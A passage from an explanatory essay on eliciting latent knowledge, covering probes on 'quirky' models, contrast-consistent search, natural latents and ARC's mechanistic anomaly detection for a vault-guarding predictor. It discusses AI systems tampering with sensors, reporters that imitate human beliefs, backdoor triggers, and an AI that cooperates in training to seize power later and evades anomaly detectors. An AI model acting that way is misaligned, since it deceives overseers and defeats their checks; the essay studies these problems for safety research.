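These results also suggest a way for the builder to influence which variables the predictor learns. ARC worried that restricting the predictor might make its forecasts worse, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments, continuous coordinates with added noise gave better forecasts than bins, whatever the amount of data. Liu and colleagues could steer the network towards forces because they already knew that Newton's equations need only the most recent positions. To do the same for the vault, the builder would need to know what kind of restriction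 leads a network to represent diamonds and thieves.

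## Do trained networks have concepts that humans lack?

The network that learned to forecast orbits as Kepler did had no variable for force, so it made its predictions without that human concept. ARC's breaker often also assumes that a capable network has concepts of its own with no simple human counterpart.

Whether a network has concepts that humans lack is a separate question from whether a reporter trained on human labels learns to report the truth or only what the labellers believe. In the three-variable vault, the predictor and the owner both have a variable for tampering, but training could produce a human simulator anyway. A network with many concepts that humans lack could have an honest reporter if training happened to find the translation into human concepts. Researchers have mostly studied the two questions with different experiments.

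### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The chess program AlphaZero taught itself to play at a superhuman level without ever seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could nevertheless read many human chess concepts from its internal activations, the numbers its neurons produce. Many of these concepts became readable around the time in training when its knowledge of openings was developing fastest.

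That search began with a list of human concepts, so it could not have found any others. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's own decisions. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and a worse one from the same tree, and looked for a direction v in the space of activations that separates them:

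minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and worse continuations, respectively. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small favours directions that involve few neurons. The constraints as printed allow v to be all zeros, which also minimises ‖v‖₁, so a working version presumably requires some minimum difference between the two sides of the inequality. The inequality reverses when AlphaZero avoids something, such as the loss of a piece.

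The researchers then kept only directions that passed two filters, one of which tested for novelty. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. If the activations from human games all lay in a plane and those from AlphaZero's games did not, the direction out of the plane would represent something that never appears in human play. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more directions than those from human games, even though AlphaZero's raw board positions spanned fewer.

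The other filter selected concepts that could be taught. Schut and colleagues showed examples of each concept to another AI that didn't know it, and kept the concept if the examples helped that AI improve. According to an earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), this filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

In one surviving example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened Black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 in order to regroup on the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, though it looks wrong because it relieves the pressure on Black and allows time to respond.

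Four of the world's top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried positions like this one, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried more positions. Schut and colleagues report that the results suggest the players got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. We can't conclude much from four players about the size of the effect or about weaker players.

This is decent evidence that a network can know something about chess that the best players don't, but weaker evidence that it has an alien ontology. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break with traditional principles, which sounds more like unfamiliar advice about how to play than unfamiliar variables for describing a position. The novelty filter also measures only what people play, so an idea could pass it even if grandmasters understand the idea but never use it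 because it seems bad.

The teachability filter, however, would have removed any AlphaZero concepts that nobody could learn from examples. Some of the discarded 97.6% may be such concepts, and some are surely noise. The researchers acknowledge that the method also looks only for concepts that correspond to a single direction.

The grandmasters added to their own understanding of chess, so they didn't receive a translation in ARC's sense either. Their learning is closer to what ARC hoped people could do with AI assistants. ARC's breaker replies that this could take too many resources for some kinds of knowledge, and an experiment that selects for teachable concepts can't refute that. Chess also has no hidden state. Players can see the whole board, so nothing is concealed from them the way a rigged camera conceals a theft.

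### Do different networks converge?

If all capable networks ended up with much the same concepts, researchers would at least have only one ontology to decode. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between pieces of data in increasingly similar ways.

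In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) questioned the measurements. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they argued that a model's size and the way researchers combine scores from different layers can both inflate similarity. For example, if two unrelated layers have a 1% chance of a high score, researchers who make 100 independent comparisons and keep the best match have a 63% chance of finding at least one high score. Larger networks usually have more layers, which gives more chances for such a match.

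Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data and measuring how high the similarity scores went by chance. After the correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models mostly disappeared for measures of overall geometry, but it remained for measures of whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both networks.

Two networks can have the same nearest neighbours but little else in common in how they arrange inputs. Suppose one network places four pictures along a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 4. Each picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the gap between the two pairs is 9 in the first and 2 in the second.

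The dispute is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can itself remove the trend when applied to the maximum over layers, so the networks might be converging globally. They arrange criteria for similarity in a lattice, with agreement on neighbours near the bottom and the agreement claimed by the original hypothesis at the top. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and extends the claim to the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge *to*. A philosophical critique, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), argues that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation, and that researchers should look at what a representation does in the working system.

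This evidence leaves the question mostly open for the vault. Huh and colleagues mainly compare models with each other, and two models could converge on concepts that people don't share. The measures are also too coarse for the cases ARC cares about. Two networks might both place a video of the real diamond next to a video of a perfect fake. Their neighbours would match completely, whether or not either network recorded which diamond was real.

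ARC's predictor also differs from the models in most of these studies because it forecasts the results of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored.

### How much can a language model put into words?

A more direct approach is to measure how much of a network's internal state corresponds to words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, to separate the concepts the model can talk about from everything else it computes.

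Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates what an activation disposes the model to say. For each layer they computed

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

where h_layer is the list of activations at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, for the same word or any later one. The average covers a thousand prompts. J therefore describes how a small change in the middle of the network tends to affect its eventual output. Combining J with the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Adding activation along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "soccer" at some point.

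Usually no more than 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that a combination of so few directions can reproduce. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

They then tested whether this small part matters. To extract the model's representation of a concept, they asked it to talk about that concept and subtracted the average representation for 100 other concepts. A median of only 6–7% of the variance in these representations lay in the J-space. Next they asked the model to think of, say, a sport and then name it. At every token position, they replaced the representation of its choice with that of another sport. The table shows how often the replacement reached the model's top five answers.

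| What the researchers swapped | Replacement in the top five |
| --- | --- |
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The J-space component of the concept | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

They rescaled the swaps to the same size, so the difference isn't due to the J-space component being smaller. When they also stopped the rest of the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, its effect on the answer fell to zero.

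The concepts in the swap test were ordinary human ones, yet about 93% of each was outside the J-space, so the experiments don't show that over 90% of the model's thinking is alien. In another test, the model correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens until the researchers asked the model to name the part of speech. The model had used a human grammatical concept without being ready to name it. Anthropic similarly reports that the model still speaks fluently and recalls simple facts when researchers prevent it from using its J-space.

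The lens would also miss most alien concepts, if there were any. It has one direction for each token, so it has none for a concept that has no word. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the basic version misses even familiar concepts that take several tokens to write. Share of variance also doesn't measure share of knowledge, since the record of a theft could account for 0.1 per cent of the variance and still determine the forecast.

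One result is more encouraging for a translator. When the model was given a protein's raw sequence, its J-space contained words for the protein's biological function. Few people could work out the function from the sequence, but the model's conclusion was in human terms. A network can thus arrive at a human concept through steps people can't follow, and a reporter needs only the conclusion. This may not help with facts that never reach the J-space, since a reporter that relied on the model to describe itself would presumably miss them.

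### Models trained to make mistakes

The other question is which answers a reporter learns to give. The simplest reporter is a probe, usually a weighted sum of a network's activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested probes on models they had trained to give wrong answers.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" describes 96 "quirky" models, made by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. These models answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make a systematic mistake when the name is Bob. In the addition dataset, a model given Bob's name should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78. The errors follow rules because random errors would poorly imitate plausible human mistakes.

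A probe trained on Alice's examples could learn either whether the statement is true or what the model is about to answer, which are the same for Alice but different for Bob. In the most demanding test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tried them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a true statement above a false one (the AUROC), so that 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53 and served as the floor. A probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87 and served as the ceiling. The best method averaged 0.79, and the share of the gap it recovered was

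(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

or 75% before rounding. The share was 89% when the questions were not harder than those in training. It varied a lot between datasets, from 40% on science questions to 92% on whether a film review is positive, leaving out two datasets where the floor and ceiling were too close together to give a meaningful figure. Larger and more capable models gave better results on average.

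Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, but those on later layers sometimes switched to tracking the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best layer's on examples like those used in training. An owner wouldn't have labels for the untrustworthy cases, and this rule doesn't require them.

These results are evidence against the view that probes will repeat whatever the model says. But they don't test for ARC's human simulator, because Alice is always right. A probe that had learned to predict Alice's answers would pass every test, including the hard questions. An experiment could distinguish it from an honest probe only if Alice were right on the easy questions and wrong on some of the hard ones.

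One of the other experiments comes closer. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's wrong labels and tested them in Alice's contexts, where the model itself answers correctly. The probes did not switch to the correct answers. The researchers take this as evidence that the network has representations that don't depend on who is answering. The result also shows that a reporter can learn its labellers' systematic mistakes and repeat them in situations where the model no longer makes them. But every label here followed Bob's rule, whereas ARC's problem arises even if labellers never make a mistake in training.

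### Doing without labels

If human labels are the problem, researchers could look for knowledge without using labels. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a forum post about the chess research, mentions Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised methods should scale to superhuman systems, as an average-case approach to eliciting latent knowledge. ARC, however, wants a method that works in the worst case.

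The best-known method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It takes a question and appends "yes" to one copy (x⁺) and "no" to the other (x⁻). It then looks for a probe p that minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second rules out a probe that always answers 50%.

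Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize this loss without tracking knowledge. For any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana, let h = 1 if the question has the feature and h = 0 if it doesn't. If a probe outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the first term is (h − h)² = 0. The second term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. A probe that only detects mentions of bananas therefore achieves the lowest possible loss. The theorem doesn't establish which probe training will find, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

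"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on prompts about film reviews with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end. Unsupervised methods that had previously detected whether a review was positive fell to 50% accuracy, and many of the resulting probes detected the extra word instead. In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice (unrelated to the truthful Alice in the quirky models). The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review.

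In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but it never stated her opinion on the question at hand. The probes from contrast-consistent search differed only in their random starting points, and almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing fairly well on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods still scored well in this experiment.

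This looks like the problem Shiller described, in which a reporter learns to read a guard's beliefs instead of the AI's. Farquhar and colleagues are cautious about that interpretation. In the experiment with stated opinions, a probe could get the same result by checking whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match, without representing anyone's beliefs.

Mallen and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite, since their unsupervised probes rarely matched the model's wrong answers. The training data probably explains much of the difference. They usually trained their probes only on Alice's examples, which contain no disagreement with the truth. When they trained contrast-consistent search on Alice's and Bob's examples together, the share of the gap it recovered on Bob's hard questions dropped from 54% to 15%. Unsupervised methods may therefore do worst on the mixed data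 they were meant to handle.

Supervised probes worked well throughout Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But the researchers point out that these probes need accurate human labels, which may be unavailable when the model knows more than the people labelling its answers.

### Newer reporters and the problem of the answer key

More recent research has moved from simple probes towards trained reporters that are more like ARC's. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two of these, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a decoder to interpret a network's activations. Its own method trains a second persona inside the model, in the hope that it will have direct access to what the model knows. Both approaches need training examples, and if people can answer all the training questions correctly, a decoder or persona that predicts what people believe could fit those examples as well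 as an honest one.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the prompt or the training data, so the model had to infer it. The researchers recovered the word using both black-box methods and methods that examine the model's internals. This shows that people can extract a fact that a model has learned to withhold. But the researchers knew the word, and it was an ordinary one, so the test involves neither mistaken labellers nor an unfamiliar concept.

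*MechELK* (2026) sets out a test on three open models that includes quirky models and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which models trained on human text tend to repeat falsehoods. TruthfulQA is closer to ARC's concern, because many people believe the wrong answers. But a reporter is scored against an answer key written by people who did not share those misconceptions. The test can therefore distinguish the truth from a popular misconception, but not from the beliefs of the best-informed people available.

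In every experiment of this kind, the people who score it must know something the labellers don't. Mallen and colleagues describe a design for this called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model check the results. For ARC's purposes, the non-experts should label only the cases they understand, and the experts should score the reporter on cases where the non-experts would be confidently wrong, since an honest reporter and a human simulator would give different answers there.

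Mallen and colleagues mention two other experiments from 2023 that share parts of this design. Burns and colleagues studied whether fine-tuning on data with errors can still bring out a capable model's knowledge. Roger and colleagues trained models to predict several proxies for an outcome, trained reporters only on examples where the proxies were accurate, and checked whether the reporters could still predict the outcome on other examples. This setup is close to the vault, with the proxies in place of the camera. According to Mallen and colleagues, the drawback is that nobody had trained the true answers into the models. A reporter may therefore fail because the model never learned the answer.

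### Tampering without a mismatch

Roger and colleagues' experiment is about measurement tampering, in which the sensors show a good outcome that didn't happen. Tampering is not evidence of ontology mismatch, so finding it in a model would not confirm all of ARC's account.

The search in the three-variable vault would pick the tampering plan even if the predictor and the owner had the same net, because it scores plans on the picture, not on the diamond. An honest reporter could then read the tampering variable directly, without translation. Training might still produce a human simulator, but the labels would cause this, not a difference in concepts.

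A mismatch can also exist without tampering. The Keplerian network had no variable for force, and it forecast the motion of planets without interfering with anything. A system that tampers on purpose probably represents the difference between what a sensor shows and what is really there. The owner wants the reporter to make that same distinction, so deliberate tampering might even be a sign that translation is easy.

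To provide evidence of a mismatch, researchers would first need to show that the network's forecasts depend on the tampering, for instance by editing its internal state and seeing the forecast change. They would then need to show that reporters have trouble reading the tampering even when trained on plenty of correct labels, including labels for the deceptive cases. If a simple reporter succeeds with those labels but fails without them, a simple translation exists, and the remaining difficulty is making training select it.

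The quirky models clearly represented the truth in a form that a weighted sum could read, even while giving Bob's answers. When Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe on correct labels for Bob's contexts, it scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 it reached in Alice's. This is perhaps unsurprising for additions and film reviews, since the models learned about both from human text.

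## Two replies: variables that models must share, and detection without translation

A linear probe that reads the truth out of a quirky model shows that a translation exists in that model, but it can't show in advance which concepts a good predictor must contain. ARC had only an intuition that a correct translation exists. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that one must exist under certain conditions. Wentworth had posed the related pointers problem in 2020.

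### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a Bayesian model of the same data. The data has at least two parts, X₁ and X₂. The two models give the data the same probabilities but may use different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever latent variable Bob uses. In the vault example, Alice is the owner, Bob is the predictor, and the function is the part of the translator f that fills in one of the owner's variables.

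Alice's variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given the value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: each part of the data is enough, on its own, to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is an example. We can measure it from a small region of the gas. Once we know the temperature, the exact state of one region gives us almost no further information about the state of a distant region.

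Redundancy is a strict condition when the data has many parts. A single roll of a die is little evidence of whether the die is loaded, but any 999 of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate. Requiring only that Λ be recoverable with any one part missing is therefore weaker. Wentworth and Lorell suggest grouping the rolls into two batches of 500. With only two parts, leaving one out leaves just the other, so the two conditions are the same.

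The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

The "if" half has a short proof. By redundancy, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ_Alice = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Given the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and independent quantities can only be always equal if they are constant. Alice's variable therefore has just one possible value for each value of Bob's, so it is a function of Bob's.

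For the "only if" half, suppose that Bob uses X₁ as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, because once we know X₁, X₂ gives no further information about it. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so her variable must also be a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Memorising half the data is an odd way to reason, but Alice wants a guarantee that covers every possible Bob, much as ARC wants a strategy that works for every possible predictor.

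Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing one part of the data, in bits. Let ε_med be the dependence between X₁ and X₂ that Bob's variable fails to account for. Then

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable once we know Bob's. ε_red appears twice because the proof uses redundancy once for each part of the data.

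### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another lands heads 10% of the time. Somebody picks one at random and flips it 20 times. X₁ is the first ten flips, X₂ is the last ten, and Alice's variable is which coin was picked.

Given the coin, the flips are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy nearly holds, because ten flips almost always reveal which coin it is. They reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.0027 bits on average. If Bob's variable fully accounts for the dependence between the two batches, it must leave at most 2 × 0.0027 = 0.0054 bits of uncertainty about the coin. Even if Bob thinks in terms of how the metal is distributed inside the coin and has no concept of bias, his variable almost entirely determines Alice's.

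Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities usually agree, but they may differ if the coin is nearly fair. Seeing one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound holds but is loose.

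This translation works in only one direction, because knowing the bias nearly settles which side came up more often, but knowing the majority leaves the bias very uncertain. The exact bias isn't a natural latent either, since no batch of flips can distinguish 0.5000 from 0.5001. The theorem covers only as much of a concept as each part of the data can reveal.

### The diamond as a natural latent

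Suppose X₁ is what the camera shows and X₂ is the reading of a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody can tamper with these sensors, "the diamond is in the room" is a natural latent. Either sensor reveals whether the diamond is there, and once we know that, neither gives us more information about the other. A predictor whose variables explain why the sensors agree must therefore represent, in some form, whether the diamond is there. ARC had no proof that such a representation exists, and the theorem provides one for this variable only.

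Suppose, as in the three-variable vault, that the chance of a robbery is 10% and that anyone who tampers rigs both sensors to report a diamond. Before looking at the sensors, the owner has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. The table gives the theorem's bound for a predictor whose variables fully explain the readings, so ε_med is zero.

| Chance of tampering | Uncertainty left after seeing one sensor | Bound on uncertainty given the predictor's variables |
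| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.045 bits | 0.089 bits |
| 100% | 0.469 bits | 0.938 bits |

Redundancy fails when somebody has tampered with every shared observation. The sensors then show a diamond whatever happens to the real one, so they provide no information about it. The bound is twice the owner's original uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

The bound in the middle row is much weaker than it looks. At 0.089 bits it is small compared with 0.469, but it is an average over all cases, and only 0.5% of them are thefts behind rigged sensors. A predictor that recorded only "the sensors show a diamond" would leave 0.045 bits of uncertainty, which is within the bound, and would miss all of those thefts.

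"The sensors show a diamond" is itself an exact natural latent. Either sensor reveals it, and once we know it there is nothing left to learn about the readings. So the theorem guarantees that the predictor represents how things look, which is all a human simulator needs.

Clean training data doesn't help, because in that data "the diamond is in the room" and "the sensors show a diamond" are both natural latents and each determines the other. They differ only when somebody tampers. So even with the theorem, the owner still has no basis for choosing between a reporter that translates and one that reports appearances.

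The owner could look for better data. If there were four sensors and nobody could tamper with two of them, the owner could put one safe sensor in each part of the data, and redundancy would hold again. But ARC's breaker can choose a case with no safe sensors. Alternatively, X₁ and X₂ could be the contents of the room at noon and a minute later, instead of sensor readings. The diamond's presence might then be a natural latent even if every camera were rigged. But the theorem applies only if the owner and the predictor agree on how to describe the room's contents and how probable they are, and the owner can't see the contents.

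Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a function exists. The function might be so long or slow that a penalty on length or computing time would still favour the human simulator. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that many kinds of mind will tend to represent natural latents. This would help explain why different networks sometimes seem to converge on similar representations.

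### Comparing reasons

ARC chose to look for tampering without finding the translation. The idea grew out of the approach that probably most excited Christiano and colleagues in 2021. Both the direct translator and the human simulator might pass a consistency penalty, but for different reasons.

Suppose people expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. The direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor has a variable for the diamond at each time, and the two variables are strongly linked. The human simulator's answers also fit it, because the simulator searches for an account of the footage that people would find plausible.

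Christiano and colleagues use "reason" to mean roughly a way of verifying that the answers are probably consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole system on many inputs and check. A more informative reason might be that a large weight connects two neurons, one for each time.

Training could then favour reporters whose answers are consistent for simple reasons, or for reasons that depend on the predictor and not on the reporter. Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to define the second kind of reason. They also suggested treating a reason as evidence for the hypothesis that the reporter has matched up the two sets of variables correctly. Suppose the odds of this hypothesis start at one to a million, and a reason is ten million times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The odds become ten to one in its favour. But if the reporter contains machinery that searches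 for consistent answers, we would expect consistency even if the hypothesis were false, so the odds hardly change. This is another case of explaining away.

Christiano and colleagues admitted that the approach was vague and that they could not give a good account of what a reason is. Over the next year, ARC shifted almost entirely to working on this approach.

### Is the diamond on camera for the usual reason?

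The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets out the simpler approach that resulted. Developers collect cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe. They then look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why it so often forecasts footage of a diamond. When a new plan leads to the same kind of forecast, they check whether the same explanation accounts for it. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection, and its detector for gliders is an example. Nobody has to find the predictor's variable for the diamond or understand the explanation.

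ARC's anomaly detector would look for unusual processing, rather than the unusual inputs that an ordinary detector looks for. It could therefore raise an alarm about a normal scene or pass a very strange one.

For example, the image of a diamond normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image still stays the same, but now because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. As with the copied strawberry, even a fake that matched the original atom for atom would not fit the usual explanation that small disturbances can't dislodge a diamond's atoms.

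As with gliders, developers would raise the alarm if some explanation covered nearly all the training data but not the new case. This can cause false alarms. If a billion mechanisms contribute equally to the diamond's apparent stability, and an explanation is allowed to leave out a billionth of the effect, it could omit any one mechanism. An ordinary forecast that relied on that mechanism would then trigger an alarm. ARC considers this problem manageable.

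The paper presents new ways of protecting the diamond as a greater concern. If the diamond always stayed safe in training because nobody tried to steal it, a brilliant defence against a real thief would be as unusual as tampering, and the detector might reject both.

ARC's suggested remedy again uses a camera and a pressure plate. In training, the two sensors agree because both depend on the diamond. For a new case, developers would consider explanations that account for nearly all the agreement in training and for each sensor's reading separately in the new case. Among these, they would look for the one that accounts for as little as possible of the agreement in the new case.

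If a thief has rigged both sensors, an explanation can meet these requirements by citing the rigging as the cause of each reading but leaving out its contribution to their agreement, which hardly mattered in training. The agreement in the new case is then unexplained, so developers raise the alarm. If the vault has fought off a thief, any explanation of the readings has to mention that the defence kept the diamond safe. The explanation already includes the link from the diamond to the agreement, because training required it, so the agreement is explained and the plan passes.

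Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also identifies a variable by what two sensors share, but when the sensors are rigged, that variable is how things look. ARC's method still treats the diamond as the link between the sensors, because the predictor linked them that way in training. This advantage depends on being able to divide an explanation into parts and measure how much each part contributes. ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, so it mostly set the two-sensor idea aside until it had one.

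Researchers can test anomaly detection on existing models. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), these models pose hard problems of this kind but no hard cases of eliciting latent knowledge. For instance, researchers can train a network with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and try to recognise each use of the trigger after seeing only normal data. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that their detectors worked well on some tasks but that none was effective across all models and tasks. They think such methods might be useful when the stakes are low. These results cover the detectors available in 2025, not the kind of explanation that ARC hopes to define.

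### Objections from a former ARC researcher

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), David Matolcsi, who had worked on ARC's theory team, criticized the plan. He thinks the most worrying problem is that nobody knows what any of the planned algorithms would look like. His other objections would apply even if ARC found a good definition of an explanation.

Matolcsi doubts that any boundary separates tampering from harmless novelty. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond, and the vault builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so that the diamond drops back into place. Nothing like this happened in training, yet the owner should be pleased. ARC's researchers agree that an event this outlandish might cause a false alarm, but Matolcsi fears that a slightly unfamiliar drill would cause one too.

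By then ARC had another proposal for distinguishing the two, based on the fact that half-finished tampering looks incoherent. If you delete half the actions from a plan that rigs two cameras, one camera might show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Deleting half of a plan that honestly defends the diamond might let the thief succeed, but then both cameras would show the theft. Developers could therefore ask the predictor what would happen if the vault carried out only some of the actions, and reject the plan if the cameras ever disagreed.

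Matolcsi likes the idea but has four objections:

- It has no clear connection to explanations. Developers could try deleting actions without any theory of why a model behaves as it does.
- The number of subsets grows exponentially. A plan with 50 actions has about 10¹⁵ of them, though he expects that an efficient search could deal with this.
- The vault might hire people to rig the cameras. Half of the instructions for hiring them would probably lead to complete tampering or none at all.
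- A thief might try to rig the cameras while the vault defends them. Deleting half of an honest defence would then leave some cameras rigged and others not, so developers would reject a good plan.

ARC might answer the objection about hired people by deleting parts of the *explanation*, such as the step where those people rig the second camera, instead of parts of the plan. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence also relies on facts such as the strength of gravity, and it's unclear what the cameras should show if one deletes gravity. ARC had no solution to the case where the thief does the tampering.

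Mechanistic anomaly detection was also meant to catch an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Matolcsi points out that such an AI arguably always acts for the same reason. It cooperates when that helps it gain power and stops cooperating when it doesn't. If "the usual reason" includes this motive, the AI's betrayal is not an anomaly. If developers define the usual reason narrowly enough to exclude the motive, they may get many more false alarms.

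To avoid arguing about what counts as an anomaly, ARC often considered an easier problem. In it, developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't, and want to predict when the two will disagree without running the slow one. Matolcsi is pessimistic about this too. The slow model might play chess by examining every possible continuation, while the fast one relies on a neural network's evaluations. They may often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how anyone would match up the steps of their reasoning. This is also an ontology mismatch, but between two models rather than a model and a human.

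His objections are strongest against using anomaly detection alone to approve plans. An owner who could investigate each alarm might tolerate many false ones. ARC says something similar about AI systems that turn against their developers, since people could examine unusual cases more closely. But closer examination won't help with the vault if the tampering can't be detected from outside.

### From explanations to probabilities

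Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on using explanations to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic. The usual approach is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but very rare ones may never turn up.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example where knowledge of the model's structure would help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, whereas waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

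ARC conjectures that structure can always make up for a lack of samples, which it calls the matching sampling principle. For every type of network, there should be an estimator that takes a short explanation of a network's structure and estimates the network's average output. In the time it would take to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs, the estimator should do at least as well as sampling:

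average squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that inputs it hasn't checked are like those it has. Suppose a simple analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs the estimator checks, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. The estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, while ordinary sampling would answer 1. The estimator may answer 1 only if it has an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. The rule is meant to guard against models that behave well whenever anyone is testing them.

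ARC hopes to build the explanation while the network trains, perhaps using about as many resources as the training itself. That would be far more than ARC's 2021 report allowed for training a reporter, though ARC now describes doubling the resources needed as a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success on simple networks with random weights. For networks with n neurons in each layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε, while ARC's method takes time proportional to n/ε². On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation, without running the network on any input.

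Random networks have no knowledge to elicit, so this is only a start. ARC compares it to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation after each small change that training makes to the weights, and ARC expects this step to be much harder.

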